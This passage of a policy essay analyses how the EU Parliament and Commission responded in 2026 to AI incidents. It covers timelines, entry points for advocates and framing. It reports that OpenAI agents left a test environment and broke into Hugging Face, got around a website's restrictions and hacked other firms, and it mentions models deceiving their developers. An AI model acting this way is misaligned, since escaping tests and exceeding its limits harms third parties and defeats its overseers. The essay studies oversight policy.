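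Renew got roughly the strategy it had asked for, though Virkkunen was probably working on it before the debate. People worried about loss of control got the public testing capacity they also wanted, but no new duty for developers. When advocates framed the issue as cybersecurity, the Commission could answer that existing cybersecurity laws and the AI Act were sufficient, as both Spanou and Virkkunen did in May.

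### After the break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. By 22 July, several members of the European Parliament had told *Der Spiegel* that they wanted more independence, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Abgeordnete fordern mehr Unabhängigkeit nach KI-Hack*.

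This incident was a much better example of losing control than Mythos, because agents had left their test environment. Yet all three members quoted called for European technological independence. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said an AI must not act outside its set limits, and concluded that Europe needed powerful AI of its own to protect companies against the next generation of attacks. Martin Schirdewan, who leads The Left, said companies like OpenAI were losing control of their technology in the race for the strongest model. He also wanted stricter safety rules.

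Alexandra Geese of the Greens made the most specific demand, that OpenAI report the incident under Article 55 of the AI Act. According to *EU-Politiker wollen Konsequenzen nach KI-Hackerangriff*, she saw it as a test of how confidently the AI Office would use its authority. Officials could act on her demand within weeks because it didn't require a new law, a majority or agreement about how dangerous AI might become.

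Kingdon's account explains reasonably well why sovereignty was popular. The Commission already had plans for gigafactories, cloud computing and chips, and politicians could present each as an answer to the incident. European computing power would help with defence, but it would not have stopped an American company's agents from leaving a test run by an American company. Proposals aimed at that problem, such as independent checks of test environments, had fewer sponsors ready to speak in the first week.

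By September the Commission's own language had changed, and its spokesman was treating loss of control over AI agents as something that had already happened. On the 7th the spokesman, Thomas Regnier, commented on an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions on a German website. "It is not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost," he said, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. He meant something narrower than safety researchers usually mean by loss of control, since people could still switch these agents off.

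Nine days later von der Leyen cited the incident in her State of the Union speech, but Help Net Security notes that she based her argument on the more familiar danger of hacking. The reaction was mixed. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members pointed out that few leading developers are in Europe.

The table counts the days from each disclosure.

| Incident | Step | Date in 2026 | Days |
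|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Debate in the internal market committee | 6 May | 29 |
| Mythos | Plenary debate | 19 May | 42 |
| Mythos | Action plan | 7 July | 91 |
| Hugging Face | Members' demands in the press | By 22 July | 6 |
| Hugging Face | AI Office's first formal requests to developers | 24 August | 39 |
| Hugging Face | Von der Leyen's speech | 16 September | 62 |
| Hugging Face | Plenary debate on global AI governance | 22 October | 98 |

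The Hugging Face incident reached the press and the Commission quickly but Parliament's plenary slowly, partly because Parliament holds no plenary sessions in late July and August. The AI Office's powers began on 2 August, so the Office's speed was partly luck. It may also have sent some of the same questions without any incident. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms.

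Neither incident seems to have led to a proposal for a law of its own. The Grok scandal produced a binding ban in about six months because a suitable law was open at the time and the ban was easy to draft. *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, describes Parliament's request for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. That request goes back to a draft report from March that asked for an international treaty on AI. According to Soares, the constitutional affairs committee backed such an agreement in October, before the plenary voted on it. Supporters of the idea had a text ready before the incident, as Kingdon would advise, but it was in a non-binding resolution.

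### When an argument can still enter

Advocates can't control when an incident happens, but they can plan around the legislative calendar, which is partly public. Less can be changed at each stage than at the one before, until implementation, when different people take over and many details are open again.

| Entry point | What can still change | What an advocate must bring |
|---|---|---|
| Before a proposal | Whether there will be a law, and what it covers | Evidence of a problem, a worked-out option with costs, and an ally in a department or cabinet |
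| Draft report | The structure of Parliament's position, and the points to which other groups must respond | A short case for the rapporteur, with an article already drafted |
| Amendment deadline | Individual articles, definitions and exceptions | Exact wording, a member to table it, and shadow rapporteurs who will defend it in a compromise |
| Trilogue | Mainly the choice between texts already on the table | A fallback that both sides could accept, and a negotiator willing to give something up for it |
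| Implementation | Guidelines, codes, standards and enforcement priorities | Tests, definitions, and evidence about a particular model or company |

Advocates have much more time on some laws than on others. On the AI Act, they had more than a year between the proposal and the committees' debate on amendments. On the omnibus, the committees chose rapporteurs in January and voted on 18 March, so a charity whose board meets every three months could have missed the whole parliamentary stage. Following the dates, at least, takes little effort. Even the European Outdoor Group, an association of outdoor-equipment companies, has published updates on the committee vote and the start of the trilogue.

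An advocate can prepare the same idea for several of these points. For agents that escape during tests, the advocate might write a costed option for the Commission's next review, a two-sentence amendment for any cybersecurity law already under negotiation, and a technical note for the AI Office. The note will probably be useful first, because after the next incident officials will need a definition of an escape before politicians have agreed on whether to legislate.

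### Is it better to be blunt?

Some advocates fear that they will lose access if they give blunt warnings. A commenter on García Martínez's essay thought that critics of AI sounded too technical and too apocalyptic for ordinary people to care. The members who answered the 2023 pause letter also found parts of it alarmist.

But they did answer it, and later cases suggest that advocates lose less access by giving blunt warnings than they fear. PauseAI held its conference inside the Parliament, a third of the lawmakers ControlAI met supported its campaign, and national leaders invited Geoffrey Hinton to Dublin. However, these cases leave out the people who never replied to an email, and Hinton would get a meeting whatever he wanted to say.

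Politicians seem to find it easier to be blunt about AI when they quote insiders, because this is less risky than predicting a catastrophe themselves. Soares reports that in the October debate, Geese cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. But the most famous insiders run AI companies, so an advocate who relies on them may also end up with the remedies they prefer.

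The opposite worry is that advocates who soften their framing will win laws aimed at the wrong risk. The Mythos debate partly supports this, because most of the remedies members proposed would help Europe defend itself or catch up, and few would make a developer keep control of its model. The action plan's testing capacity is evidence against it, since it could help with both problems.

The reason advocates give for a clause also affects whether it survives negotiations. Suppose a shadow rapporteur supports a clause requiring independent testing because it gives small companies confidence in the models they buy. In the trilogue, the Council offers those companies a helpdesk and a standard contract instead. She can accept in good conscience, because the offer serves the purpose she was told about. If she had known that the tests were also meant to find models that deceive their developers,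 she would have had a reason to refuse.

Advocates also meet the same officials for years. An adviser may feel misled if they learn from a website that the expert who spoke to them about small businesses mainly fears human extinction, even if everything the expert said was true. Advocates are safer mentioning the larger concern briefly at the first meeting and spending the rest of the meeting on issues the adviser can act on.

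An experiment could settle part of the dispute about access. A group could send a meeting request that mentions extinction to a random half of the roughly 720 offices of members of the European Parliament, send one that mentions cyberattacks to the other half, and count how many agree. If 10% of offices normally agree, a test of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. It would not show which version leads to better laws, because most of those offices never work closely on a law about AI.
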